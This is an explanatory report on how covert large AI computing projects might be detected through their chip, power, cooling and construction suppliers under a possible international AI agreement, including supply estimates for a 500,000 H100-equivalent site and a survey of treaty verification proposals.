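# Finding hidden AI computing projects through their specialised suppliers

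## What a covert AI compute project is and why its suppliers matter

A covert AI compute project, or covert project, is an AI computing effort that a state or company hides from the other parties to an agreement. "Compute" means computing power, both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the work those chips can do. If two rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know that the other wasn't carrying on as before in a large secret facility. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk.

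A large AI facility is hard to build alone because it needs thousands of chips, large power transformers, cooling equipment, and engineers who have done this before. Most of these come from outside firms. Some of those firms are specialised suppliers, which offer a product or skill that a large AI facility needs and few others can provide. Their order books, shipping records and staff may provide evidence of a project that its owner has mentioned to nobody else.

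### Why an agreement would count chips

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Inspectors can track chips more easily than algorithms, which can be carried on a memory stick or in somebody's head. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants work on superintelligence halted. They think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

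Their draft limits each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations). It bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. To see what that means in hardware one needs a common unit, since chips differ in speed. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so that 10,000 chips of half its speed count as 5,000 H100e. In training, an H100 manages very roughly $r = 4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A run of $C$ operations on $N$ such chips then takes

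$$t = \frac{C}{N\,r}.$$

Training would reach the banned level of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month on 1,000 chips, or about five years on 16. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 H100e outside a monitored facility, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, equivalent to nearly four months on 1,000 H100s.

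Other researchers set a higher threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The difference matters a lot for monitoring through suppliers. A thousand H100s draw a megawatt or two, as plenty of ordinary factories do, so their owner can buy most of the electrical equipment without attracting notice. A project a hundred times larger has to buy from specialised suppliers.

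A known weakness of counting chips is that the same chips can do more each year. Scher and colleagues accept that a model trained at their threshold in future will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained at that scale today, so they add restrictions on research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's summary of another proposal, says that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between states that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Obeying a limit also doesn't guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could prove that a model used fewer than some number of operations without settling whether that number was the right limit.

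### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. If the rule were "no training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP", verification would cover anything that lets one state become confident that another has complied. Verification involves two tasks that need quite different tools.

One task is to verify declared computing, meaning the data centres that a state has reported. The inspector knows where the chips are and needs to find out what they have been used for. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that compare power use with the claimed workload. Much of this technology still needs development, but the task resembles an audit, because the inspector has the state's declaration to check.

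The other task is to show that no undeclared computing exists. Baker and colleagues split this task in two. A monitor must confirm that the owners of known AI data centres have accounted for all their use, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. An undeclared facility is a site holding AI chips that its owner should have reported under an agreement but did not. Tapping the cables in a declared data centre gives no information about an undeclared facility elsewhere. Suppliers matter here because an undeclared facility still needs equipment such as a transformer.

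Another difference is that an inspector can finish checking a declared site, whereas a search for undeclared sites has no natural end. A single invoice can reveal a hidden facility, but even a thousand innocent ones don't rule one out. Anyone who claims that spying on suppliers could show that no covert project exists has to address this problem.

States have long relied on national technical means for such searches. These are a state's own ways of monitoring another's compliance without its help, such as satellites and signals interception. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos. Baker and colleagues make national intelligence activities, including human sources and hacking, one of their six "layers" of verification. They like this layer because it has precedent and a state may be able to carry it out alone, but they note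 that it is adversarial, that third parties have trouble checking its results, and that its effectiveness is unclear. They rank satellite images and open-source information lower still, as supplements.

Good monitoring would have to achieve timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the violator benefits. Suppose a hidden facility takes twelve months to build and then six months to train a model. An alarm in month ten leaves eight months for protests, a demand for inspection, or sanctions. An alarm in month nineteen comes after the owner has a finished model and can copy it anywhere. The time available depends on the size of the project. The forecasters whose plan Astral Codex Ten summarises calculate that a state hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. If they are right, a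 monitor could be slow to detect a project of that size, but not one using a much larger share of the state's chips.

A false alarm occurs when monitors mistake a lawful activity for a sign of a covert project. A cryptocurrency miner may order the same transformers as an AI facility, and a commercial developer may be hiding a tenant's name only from competitors. A monitor who treats every such case as a suspected violation will soon have more accusations than anyone can investigate, and the accused state will have good reason to stop cooperating.

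### How a supplier could reveal a project

A large facility needs scarce equipment and skills, and the firms and people who provide them learn something about the project. A monitor who can observe these suppliers may therefore be able to detect the project. The monitor hopes to find a procurement signature, which is the pattern of orders, hires, shipments and payments that a project leaves among its suppliers.

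Each step in tracing a covert project through its suppliers can fail. A government that expects an agreement can stockpile equipment before signing it. A supplier may sell to a front company and know only that a buyer in a certain province wanted forty cooling units. The monitor may have neither legal nor covert access to that supplier. Even with full access, the monitor may be unable to distinguish that order from a bank's order for forty units.

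There are three things to look for: chips, buildings and people.

Chips are the most distinctive of these supplies, and few firms make them. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the few companies able to design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China among the few able to manufacture them. In principle, a monitor could subtract the chips in declared facilities from the total these firms have produced, then look for the rest. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that governments force the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records for this comparison, with satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. This is persuasive when the manufacturer is outside the suspected state's control, but much less so when it is inside, since a government willing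 to hide a data centre would presumably be willing to have a factory's records altered. Chips are also small enough to smuggle.

Data centres are harder to move than chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI chips sit in giant data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Such a site needs grid connections, transformers, cooling and a construction crew, and the suppliers of these keep records that are independent of the chip factory's. These records are useful mainly because a state trying to deceive a monitor who checks both sets would have to falsify both and keep them consistent. A smaller site, or one inside an existing industrial complex, leaves less evidence.

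People remember what they worked on and can reveal it, deliberately or by accident. Baker and colleagues rely on this for three of their six layers: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They consider these layers the most readily available, since whistleblowing requires no new technology. They also say that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Using suppliers increases the number of accomplices. An engineer from a cooling firm who spends three weeks at a site may not have sworn loyalty to the state, although a careful state would hire only people who had.

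### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but they are not publicly known to be negotiating a limit on it, so there is nothing yet to verify.

The current talks began at a three-day summit in Washington in September. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the two governments would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' texts and shows that the Chinese State Council's version of the same sentence uses "AI". American statements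 about "superintelligence" therefore don't reliably show whether the two sides have discussed superintelligence as the treaty drafts define it, which is AI far beyond human ability.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

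Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The only concrete item Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nobody announced a limit on computing power, a duty to declare data centres, or inspections. The dispute over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

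That quarrel also makes monitoring harder. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent told CNBC, as AsiaOne reported, that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they "try to build out their own chip stack". He thought they were probably many years behind. But Nvidia has no sales records for a Chinese facility that runs on Chinese chips. As China supplies more of its own needs, American monitors can reach fewer of the relevant suppliers without Beijing's permission or espionage.

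The proposals for an actual limit come from outside government:

- Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the US and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, with chips gathered into monitored facilities and intelligence agencies helping to find the strays. They say themselves that the political will does not yet exist.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal under which companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open. Its scenario, which the forecasters offer as advice and not as a prediction, has the US and China agreeing in 2029.
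- The commentary in AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors work inside the other's AI companies and read their logs and messages.
- Baker and colleagues advocate no particular limit. They set out how states could verify one, whatever it was.

Support for preparing such a deal has grown during 2026. On July 28, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use their September meeting to start creating time for AI control to catch up.

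These proposals differ sharply in how much they rely on the search for hidden projects. The commentary in AI Frontiers treats the search as a remaining task that chip records can largely settle. The AI Futures Project studied covert projects separately and in detail, and its follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, reports that team members had held different intuitions on the subject and remained substantially uncertain.

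### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement is about engineering. If a large AI facility can run on equipment that any builder buys, there are no specialised suppliers to watch. The questions are therefore what such a facility must buy, how many firms sell it, and which of their staff would notice an unusual order. Researchers can answer these fairly well from market data and technical specifications.

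They don't show whether anyone would act on the sign. The best evidence on that comes from past cases. Secret nuclear, chemical and biological programmes also bought specialised goods abroad, and investigators have more recently traced smuggled AI chips and unannounced data centres. These cases are biased in a way that is difficult to correct, because they exclude programmes that no one ever found. Working out how much we can infer from a supplier's silence therefore takes a probability model as well as a list of cases, and the answer will depend on how likely a real project was to produce a noticeable sign.

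A state that hacks an electrical transformer maker to look for evidence of cheating may be violating the law of the country where the firm is based, and the firm may have done nothing wrong. If the intrusion is discovered, it could also damage the agreement it was meant to protect.

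## What a large AI facility must buy and whom it must hire

Some of what a large AI facility needs comes from a handful of factories and has no use outside AI. Much of the rest consists of products that steelworks and hospitals also buy. What a monitor could learn from a supplier depends on which kind of product the supplier sells.

### Chips and memory

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much AI hardware exists, and its database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers only these five companies because they account for the large majority of capacity. Nvidia alone shipped about 65% of the five companies' total in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

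TSMC holds roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip production capacity. Nearly every high-end AI chip goes through a packaging process (TSMC's is called CoWoS) that joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM produced outside China. Epoch AI puts production times at 8 to 14 weeks for the processor, 8 to 16 for the memory and 6 to 10 for packaging. These times cover only manufacturing, and a new customer must also find a free production slot.

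China has about ten AI chip designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count every chip, lists nine besides Huawei. Together they had sold chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, compared with Huawei's 700,000. Huawei relies on one manufacturer, SMIC, for volume production, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Only CXMT and the much smaller XMC make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in China in any quantity, and both are just beginning to expand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM and another 750,000 will use slower memory.

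The other buyers of these chips are almost all AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them.

### Switches and optical links

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data through network switches and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco supply most of the fastest switch chips outside China, and Huawei builds its own.

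Transceivers come from many more firms, many of them Chinese. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) covers Innolight, Eoptolink, Accelink, Hisense Broadband and HG Genuine, among others. The scarce part is the laser inside the transceiver. Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric hold about 72% of the market for the type that the fastest long links use, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) reports that Nvidia has reserved so much of the capacity to make these lasers that delivery times run beyond 2027.

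Telecom operators and ordinary data centres also buy optical parts, though AI clusters drive demand for the fastest ones. Because optical parts are scarce, cloud builders that used two or three suppliers now use five to seven, according to a market report summarised in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. A monitor would therefore need access to more firms to see the same purchases.

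### Transformers, turbines and generators

A large site takes power from the grid at high voltage and steps it down with power transformers, each the size of a house and built to order. Switchgear isolates and protects the circuits. *Transformers in 2026*, a survey of the American market by the trade magazine POWER, lists nearly a dozen manufacturers that are adding capacity, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Prolec GE and HD Hyundai Electric. China also has several large manufacturers, including TBEA and China XD.

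American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in mid-2025 and 144 weeks for the step-up type that connects a power station to the grid. Switchgear took 44 weeks. pv magazine USA (2026) cites PwC analysts who said the wait for the highest-capacity units had reached as much as four years by May 2026. Utilities, factories, wind and solar farms and charging networks all compete with AI facilities for this equipment. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they only ask their usual suppliers. He has an interest in saying so, but if he's even partly right, a determined buyer could avoid the queue that a monitor would be watching.

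Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. In China, Dongfang Electric, Shanghai Electric and Harbin Electric also build them, mostly using foreign technology for the larger models. Siemens Energy's chief executive puts the wait for a turbine at about three years (EUCI), while a regional head of Mitsubishi Power says five (S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026)). A Siemens sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, and that data centre developers accounted for most of its recent orders, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026).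 Utilities, gas exporters and Middle Eastern states replacing oil-fired plants are also waiting for turbines.

Backup generators are mostly diesel sets of two to three megawatts. Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce, Rehlko and Mitsubishi are the main international makers, and Weichai and Yuchai are among the Chinese ones. Buyers of the largest sets have commonly waited a year or two for delivery. Hospitals, airports and banks may also want backup generators.

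### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. In the newest sites, liquid flowing through metal plates carries heat away from the chips, and pumping units (coolant distribution units) transfer that heat to a building-wide water loop. Chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors.

The chillers that sit outside an AI facility are the same kind that office blocks and factories use. Carrier, Trane, Daikin and Johnson Controls sell them, as do Gree and Midea in China, and dozens of smaller firms could fill part of an order. Delivery takes from months to about a year. Indoor liquid cooling for racks that draw over 100 kilowatts each is stronger evidence of an AI project, because few users outside AI and scientific supercomputing pack hardware that densely. Vertiv, Schneider Electric and the Chinese firm Envicool sell this equipment, but pumps, pipes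 and heat exchangers aren't difficult to make, so a state could bring in a new supplier within a year or so.

### Designers, electricians and commissioning engineers

Contractors are harder to count than factories. A large site needs a design firm, a general contractor, electrical and mechanical subcontractors, and a commissioning team, which runs the finished power and cooling systems at full load before anyone relies on them. Many firms can build the shell, but high-voltage electricians and commissioning engineers are scarcer, and chip factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres compete for them. A shortage of workers raises pay and delays start dates, so there is no delivery time to quote. In China, state-owned construction groups and design institutes could do all of this work.

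A facility's designers and builders understand it better than any parts supplier does. An electrical designer knows the site's power demand to the megawatt, and the layout of the halls reveals the density of the racks. Lawful projects also do little to guard such information. Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI data centres, drew on a building contractor's statements about its part in Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a local government announcement that a building had completed its acceptance filing.

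### A site of 500,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose a state wants 500,000 H100e in one place. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is about six times the size of the Huawei site at Horinger and a little under half the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. At the useful speed assumed earlier, such a site would pass the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under an hour and a half.

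Epoch AI's method gives the power demand:

$$P = N \times w \times 1.74 \times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips and $w$ is the rated power of each. The factor 1.74 accounts for the other equipment in the computer halls, such as ordinary processors, memory, network switches and storage. Multiplying these three gives the IT power. The last factor, $k$, accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI sets it at 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

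An H100 draws 700 watts. Half a million of them need $500{,}000 \times 700 \times 1.74$, or about 610 megawatts of IT power, and 730 to 850 megawatts for the whole site. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does the work of about 2.5 H100s and draws up to 1,200 watts. About the same amount of computing would therefore take 200,000 B200s, which need about 420 megawatts of IT power and 500 to 585 megawatts for the whole site.

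Real sites give a check on these figures. According to Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, a data centre in Atlanta runs 11,000 H100s and some older chips, 11,470 H100e in total, on 17.3 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, while the formula gives 1.2, so the H100 figures may be a fifth too low. Horinger, which runs Huawei's chips, uses 170 megawatts of IT power for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site of 500,000 H100e would need more than a gigawatt. Google's newest chips would use less power. The projection in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) works out at 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, or about 220 megawatts of IT power for a site of the same size.

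The other quantities follow from the power demand, with some round assumptions:

- Each large transformer handles 100 megavolt-amperes, and the site keeps one spare for every five.
- Each generator supplies 3 megawatts, and together they back up the whole site.
- A cooling tower removes 30 megawatts of heat, as at Google's Omaha site, where Epoch AI counted seven towers with 210 megawatts of capacity between them. A large air-cooled chiller removes about 2.
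- Construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is Epoch AI's figure. On-site labour takes a fifth of that at $200,000 per worker-year, work lasts two years, and the peak workforce is one and a half times the average.

| | H100 | B200 | Huawei chips, at Horinger's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 200,000 | about 650,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 610 | 420 | 1,050 |
| Whole site (MW) | 730–850 | 500–585 | 1,260–1,470 |
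| Large transformers | 10–11 | 8–9 | 17–20 |
| Backup generators | 240–285 | 170–195 | 420–490 |
| Cooling towers | 21–29 | 14–20 | 35–49 |
| or air-cooled chillers | 305–425 | 210–290 | 525–735 |
| Peak workforce | 5,500 | 3,800 | 9,400 |

The generator row is an upper limit. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power than their peak demand, and a covert project that could tolerate an interrupted training run might install hardly any. The workforce row is the least certain and could easily be off by half in either direction.

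Chips are the only purchase that would make up a large share of yearly output, and only in China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei will produce 880,000. The site would need about 2% of Nvidia's output for the year or 57% of Huawei's.

The site's other purchases would take a much smaller share of supply. If each B200 needs two to four fast transceivers, the site needs 400,000 to 800,000, around 1% of the 63 million that TrendForce forecast for 2026. A Huawei site would need more per chip, because Huawei links its racks optically into much larger units. Factories worldwide can build 60 to 70 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. A site that generated all its own power from gas would take about 1% of that capacity with B200s and 2% with Huawei's chips.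 In China, the site would more likely draw on the grid and need no turbines.

The comparison for transformers is cruder. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) charts the power-transformer capacity that factories in the United States, Mexico and South Korea are adding, on a scale of hundreds of units a year. China connected more than 400 gigawatts of new power stations in 2024, nearly all through transformers, and even the Huawei version of the site amounts to less than half a percent of that.

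The B200 site's demand for generators and cooling equipment can be compared with that of the AI building boom. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, and nearly all opened in 2024 or later. That is roughly seven gigawatts a year, enough for some 2,300 generators if every site had full backup. The B200 site would add about 8% to that demand. It would add less to the true total, because the database covers under half of the world's AI capacity and excludes other buyers of generators, such as hospitals. China makes more air-conditioning equipment than any other country and employs tens of millions of construction workers, so forty cooling towers and 9,400 labourers would not stand out in national figures.

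### Which orders are telling

Ranked by how strongly a single order points to an AI facility, the inputs fall into three groups.

- Scarce and specific to AI: the chips, HBM and advanced packaging. Liquid cooling for very dense racks, and the fastest transceivers and their lasers, belong at the bottom of this group because they have some other buyers.
- Scarce but widely used: gas turbines, large transformers, high-voltage switchgear, the biggest diesel generators and commissioning engineers. An order shows that somebody is building something large.
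- Common: chillers, cooling towers, cable, concrete, smaller transformers and general construction labour.

Combinations of purchases are more revealing than this ranking suggests. A 500-megawatt grid connection might serve an aluminium smelter, but a smelter doesn't need 200 chillers. A monitor who could match orders across suppliers by delivery address would learn far more than from any one supplier's order book, so a careful buyer would presumably use a different front company for each supplier.

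The early orders, which would give a monitor time to respond, are ambiguous. A developer who starts from bare ground has to order transformers two or more years before they arrive, and turbines even earlier. Chips, the unmistakable order, can come last. Epoch AI assumes three months between a finished building and working servers at Horinger, so a site may be nearly ready by the time the developer orders chips.

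Better chips make an AI facility harder to find through its electrical suppliers, because it needs less power. The same computing power takes about 1,050 megawatts with the chips at Horinger and about 220 with Google's newest. A state that can get the best chips therefore buys much less electrical equipment than one that depends on its own weaker chips, which must build infrastructure on the scale of a small power station. At present, this makes China easier to monitor than the United States.

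### What weakens the signature

Stockpiling is the simplest way to leave no orders for a monitor to find. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million Ascend chips. For the Ascend model that used most of that memory, this equals roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e, or enough for one and a half to three of the example sites. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but it shows how much firms can buy with a year's warning of a rule. Chipmakers also hold stock. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025. Each equals an H100 in raw speed, so this stock of a single product exceeded the computing power of the whole example site. Transformers and generators can also be stored for years. Chips, however, lose value as better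 ones appear, and a developer with a full stockpile would still need to hire a commissioning team.

Splitting the project across many sites removes the need for most of the scarce electrical equipment. If it were split into fifty sites of 10,000 H100e, each site would hold 4,000 B200s and draw 10 to 12 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized factory. A local utility can serve that with equipment from the common group. Epoch AI acknowledges that its methods miss many sites under 100 megawatts and that these could together hold a significant amount of computing. However, the project would still need the same total number of chips, and it would have to deal with a landlord and a set of electricians at each site. The developers would also have to train one model over long-distance links, which is slower unless they adapt their methods to it.

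Old industrial sites already have a power supply. A smelter making 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year uses roughly 770 megawatts, more than the B200 site needs. A state that converted one to house AI chips could keep the grid connection and much of the high-voltage equipment. It would still have to buy cooling equipment, because a smelter lets its heat escape through the roof, which wouldn't keep chips cool enough.

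State-owned suppliers pose a different problem because the orders exist but the monitor can't see them. China could equip the Huawei version of the site without involving a foreign firm in final assembly. It could get chips from Huawei and SMIC, memory from CXMT, transceivers from Innolight and transformers from China XD, and have a state group do the construction. Some of these companies are private, but none could easily refuse a government request to keep the orders secret. The state could also record the transformers as purchases for a grid programme that is already buying thousands of them. Monitors abroad could then see only the machines and materials that Chinese factories import further up the supply chain.

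Lawful data-centre construction also provides cover for a hidden project. China had 633 large data centres and 60 dedicated AI computing centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), and has built heavily since. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba were expected to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026 (Chip Briefing, *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*). *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that the planned network would run on 80% domestic chips. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the example site would cost $16 billion with B200s and about $40 billion with Huawei's chips. That is a noticeable share of spending even in this boom, but a monitor would have to know where the money went. An agreement that allowed commercial AI to keep growing would leave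 this cover in place.

The boom also makes subtracting declared chips from total supply an unreliable way to find hidden ones. ChinaTalk estimates that the computing power available to China is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100e, six times the size of the example site. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggled chips and from Chinese firms renting computing abroad. Inspectors with access to company records could narrow the range considerably. For now, an outside observer could not tell from the totals if half a million H100e were missing.

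### Would longer Chinese delivery times give a project away?

*America's Superintelligence Project* uses supplier delays as evidence of a hidden national effort. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote it for Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, after interviewing more than 100 specialists. They argue that Chinese factories make many of the parts American data centres need, and that Beijing won't put American projects ahead of its own. They therefore expect delivery times for Chinese generators, transformers and other parts to "start to lengthen mysteriously", and call this a sign that China is quietly diverting components to its own facilities. TIME repeated the prediction when the report came out (Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

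Harris and Harris write in a footnote to the report that if China is clever about it, Americans will see only lengthening delays and attribute them to higher demand, rush orders or shipping problems. This undermines most of the claim, because such delays are of little use as a sign unless somebody can distinguish them from delays with innocent causes.

The market record doesn't distinguish between them either. Transformer delivery times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Most of the increase therefore came before the prediction, and before the January 2025 Chinese investment programme that Harris and Harris cite as the reason to expect diversion. In the quarter when their report appeared, the average wait for step-up transformers fell slightly, to 143 weeks. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes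 the surge in demand for these transformers to renewable energy. Waits for the largest units have since grown, but analysts attribute this to demand and shortages of raw materials.

Transformers would probably have become scarce even without Chinese diversion. Buyers of gas turbines, a rough comparison, now wait three to five years, at least as long as transformer buyers. Chinese diversion can hardly explain the turbine delays, because the three firms that dominate production are German, American and Japanese.

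The small number of transformers involved also counts against the claim. The Huawei version of the example site needs at most 20 large transformers. Ten such sites would need at most 200 over several years, while a few countries outside China are adding enough capacity to make hundreds more each year. The extra demand wouldn't change average delivery times enough to be distinguished from the effect of a tariff, and American tariffs and limits on Chinese content have been changing throughout.

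A narrower version of the idea might still work. A monitor could compare the delivery times that Chinese and non-Chinese factories quote for the same model of equipment on the same date, and those that Chinese factories quote to foreign and domestic buyers. If waits grew only for foreigners buying from China, diversion would be a reasonable suspicion, though a lawful expansion of China's grid or its declared data centres would produce the same gap. To rule that out, the monitor would need the factories' order books, because published averages don't show who took the missing production slots.

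## Proposals for monitoring suppliers under an agreement

Manufacturers of electrical transformers keep their order books private, so a monitor can see them only with permission or by stealing them. Researchers who design AI treaties have mostly looked for ways to get permission, and they have focused much more on chip makers than on firms that sell transformers, cooling equipment or construction services.

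### Suppliers in the treaty studies

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods and sort them by whose consent each one needs. Five don't need the suspected state's consent: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, so the state has to let inspectors in. The last two depend on chips built to report their own location or use. None of the ten is specifically about equipment suppliers, but the customs data method comes close. Governments would look for imports of AI chips or other critical components "far exceeding the known requirements of declared facilities" in a region. Any supplier monitoring would depend mainly on this kind of comparison between purchases and declared sites.

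Baker and colleagues list fifteen "supplementary" mechanisms, including public statements and private documents from firms that supply data centres, which they think a monitor could use without much new research. They call the method supplementary because it can't do any of the main verification tasks alone, or because a state could clearly get around it. It is still useful because getting around one method may expose the state to another. For instance, a state that puts a data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few firms that have built one, and somebody at that firm could reveal the project. They concede that the state might build underground instead, or inside what looks like another kind of plant, though they expect that to cost more and involve more people. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also calls it unclear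 whether anyone could build underwater sites big enough to train frontier models.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an appendix on finding chips, which lists heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people whose interviews could expose an undeclared site. It also calls for several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. For one state checking another, Scher and colleagues rate these records "very useful" for clusters of every size from 100,000 H100e down to 16, but interviews only "somewhat useful" at any size. For a government searching its own territory, they rate interviews very useful down to 100 H100e, presumably because a technician can't easily refuse to answer his own government. These ratings are judgements, not test results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also relies on judgement, cataloguing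 28 mechanisms, with a separate group for covert projects, and ranking them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that states can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that a state acting alone can learn the broad shape of another's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably tell what its computers are doing. One scheme they favour puts verification hardware inside data centres, so it covers only declared sites.

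*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and shows how little attention equipment suppliers get. To find hidden capacity, six would use satellites, five would protect whistleblowers and four would use interviews or human sources. The comparison has no category for the records of firms that sell power or cooling equipment.

This neglect matters because anyone who wants to cheat can choose the easiest method. As Baker and colleagues point out, a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, and excellent audits of declared sites achieve little if hiding a site is easy.

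### One transformer order, step by step

None of these researchers has published a full design for monitoring suppliers, but their proposals contain most of the parts, which together form a six-step procedure.

| Step | Who must consent | What the supplier reveals | If the supplier belongs to the suspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of covered suppliers | The supplier's government | Its products and capacity | The state can omit a factory or understate its output |
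| Reports of sales and large enquiries | The supplier's government, by law | Buyer, delivery address, size, number and date | Officials can edit the reports |
| Matching against declared sites | Both sides, which must declare their sites | Nothing more | No better than the reports |
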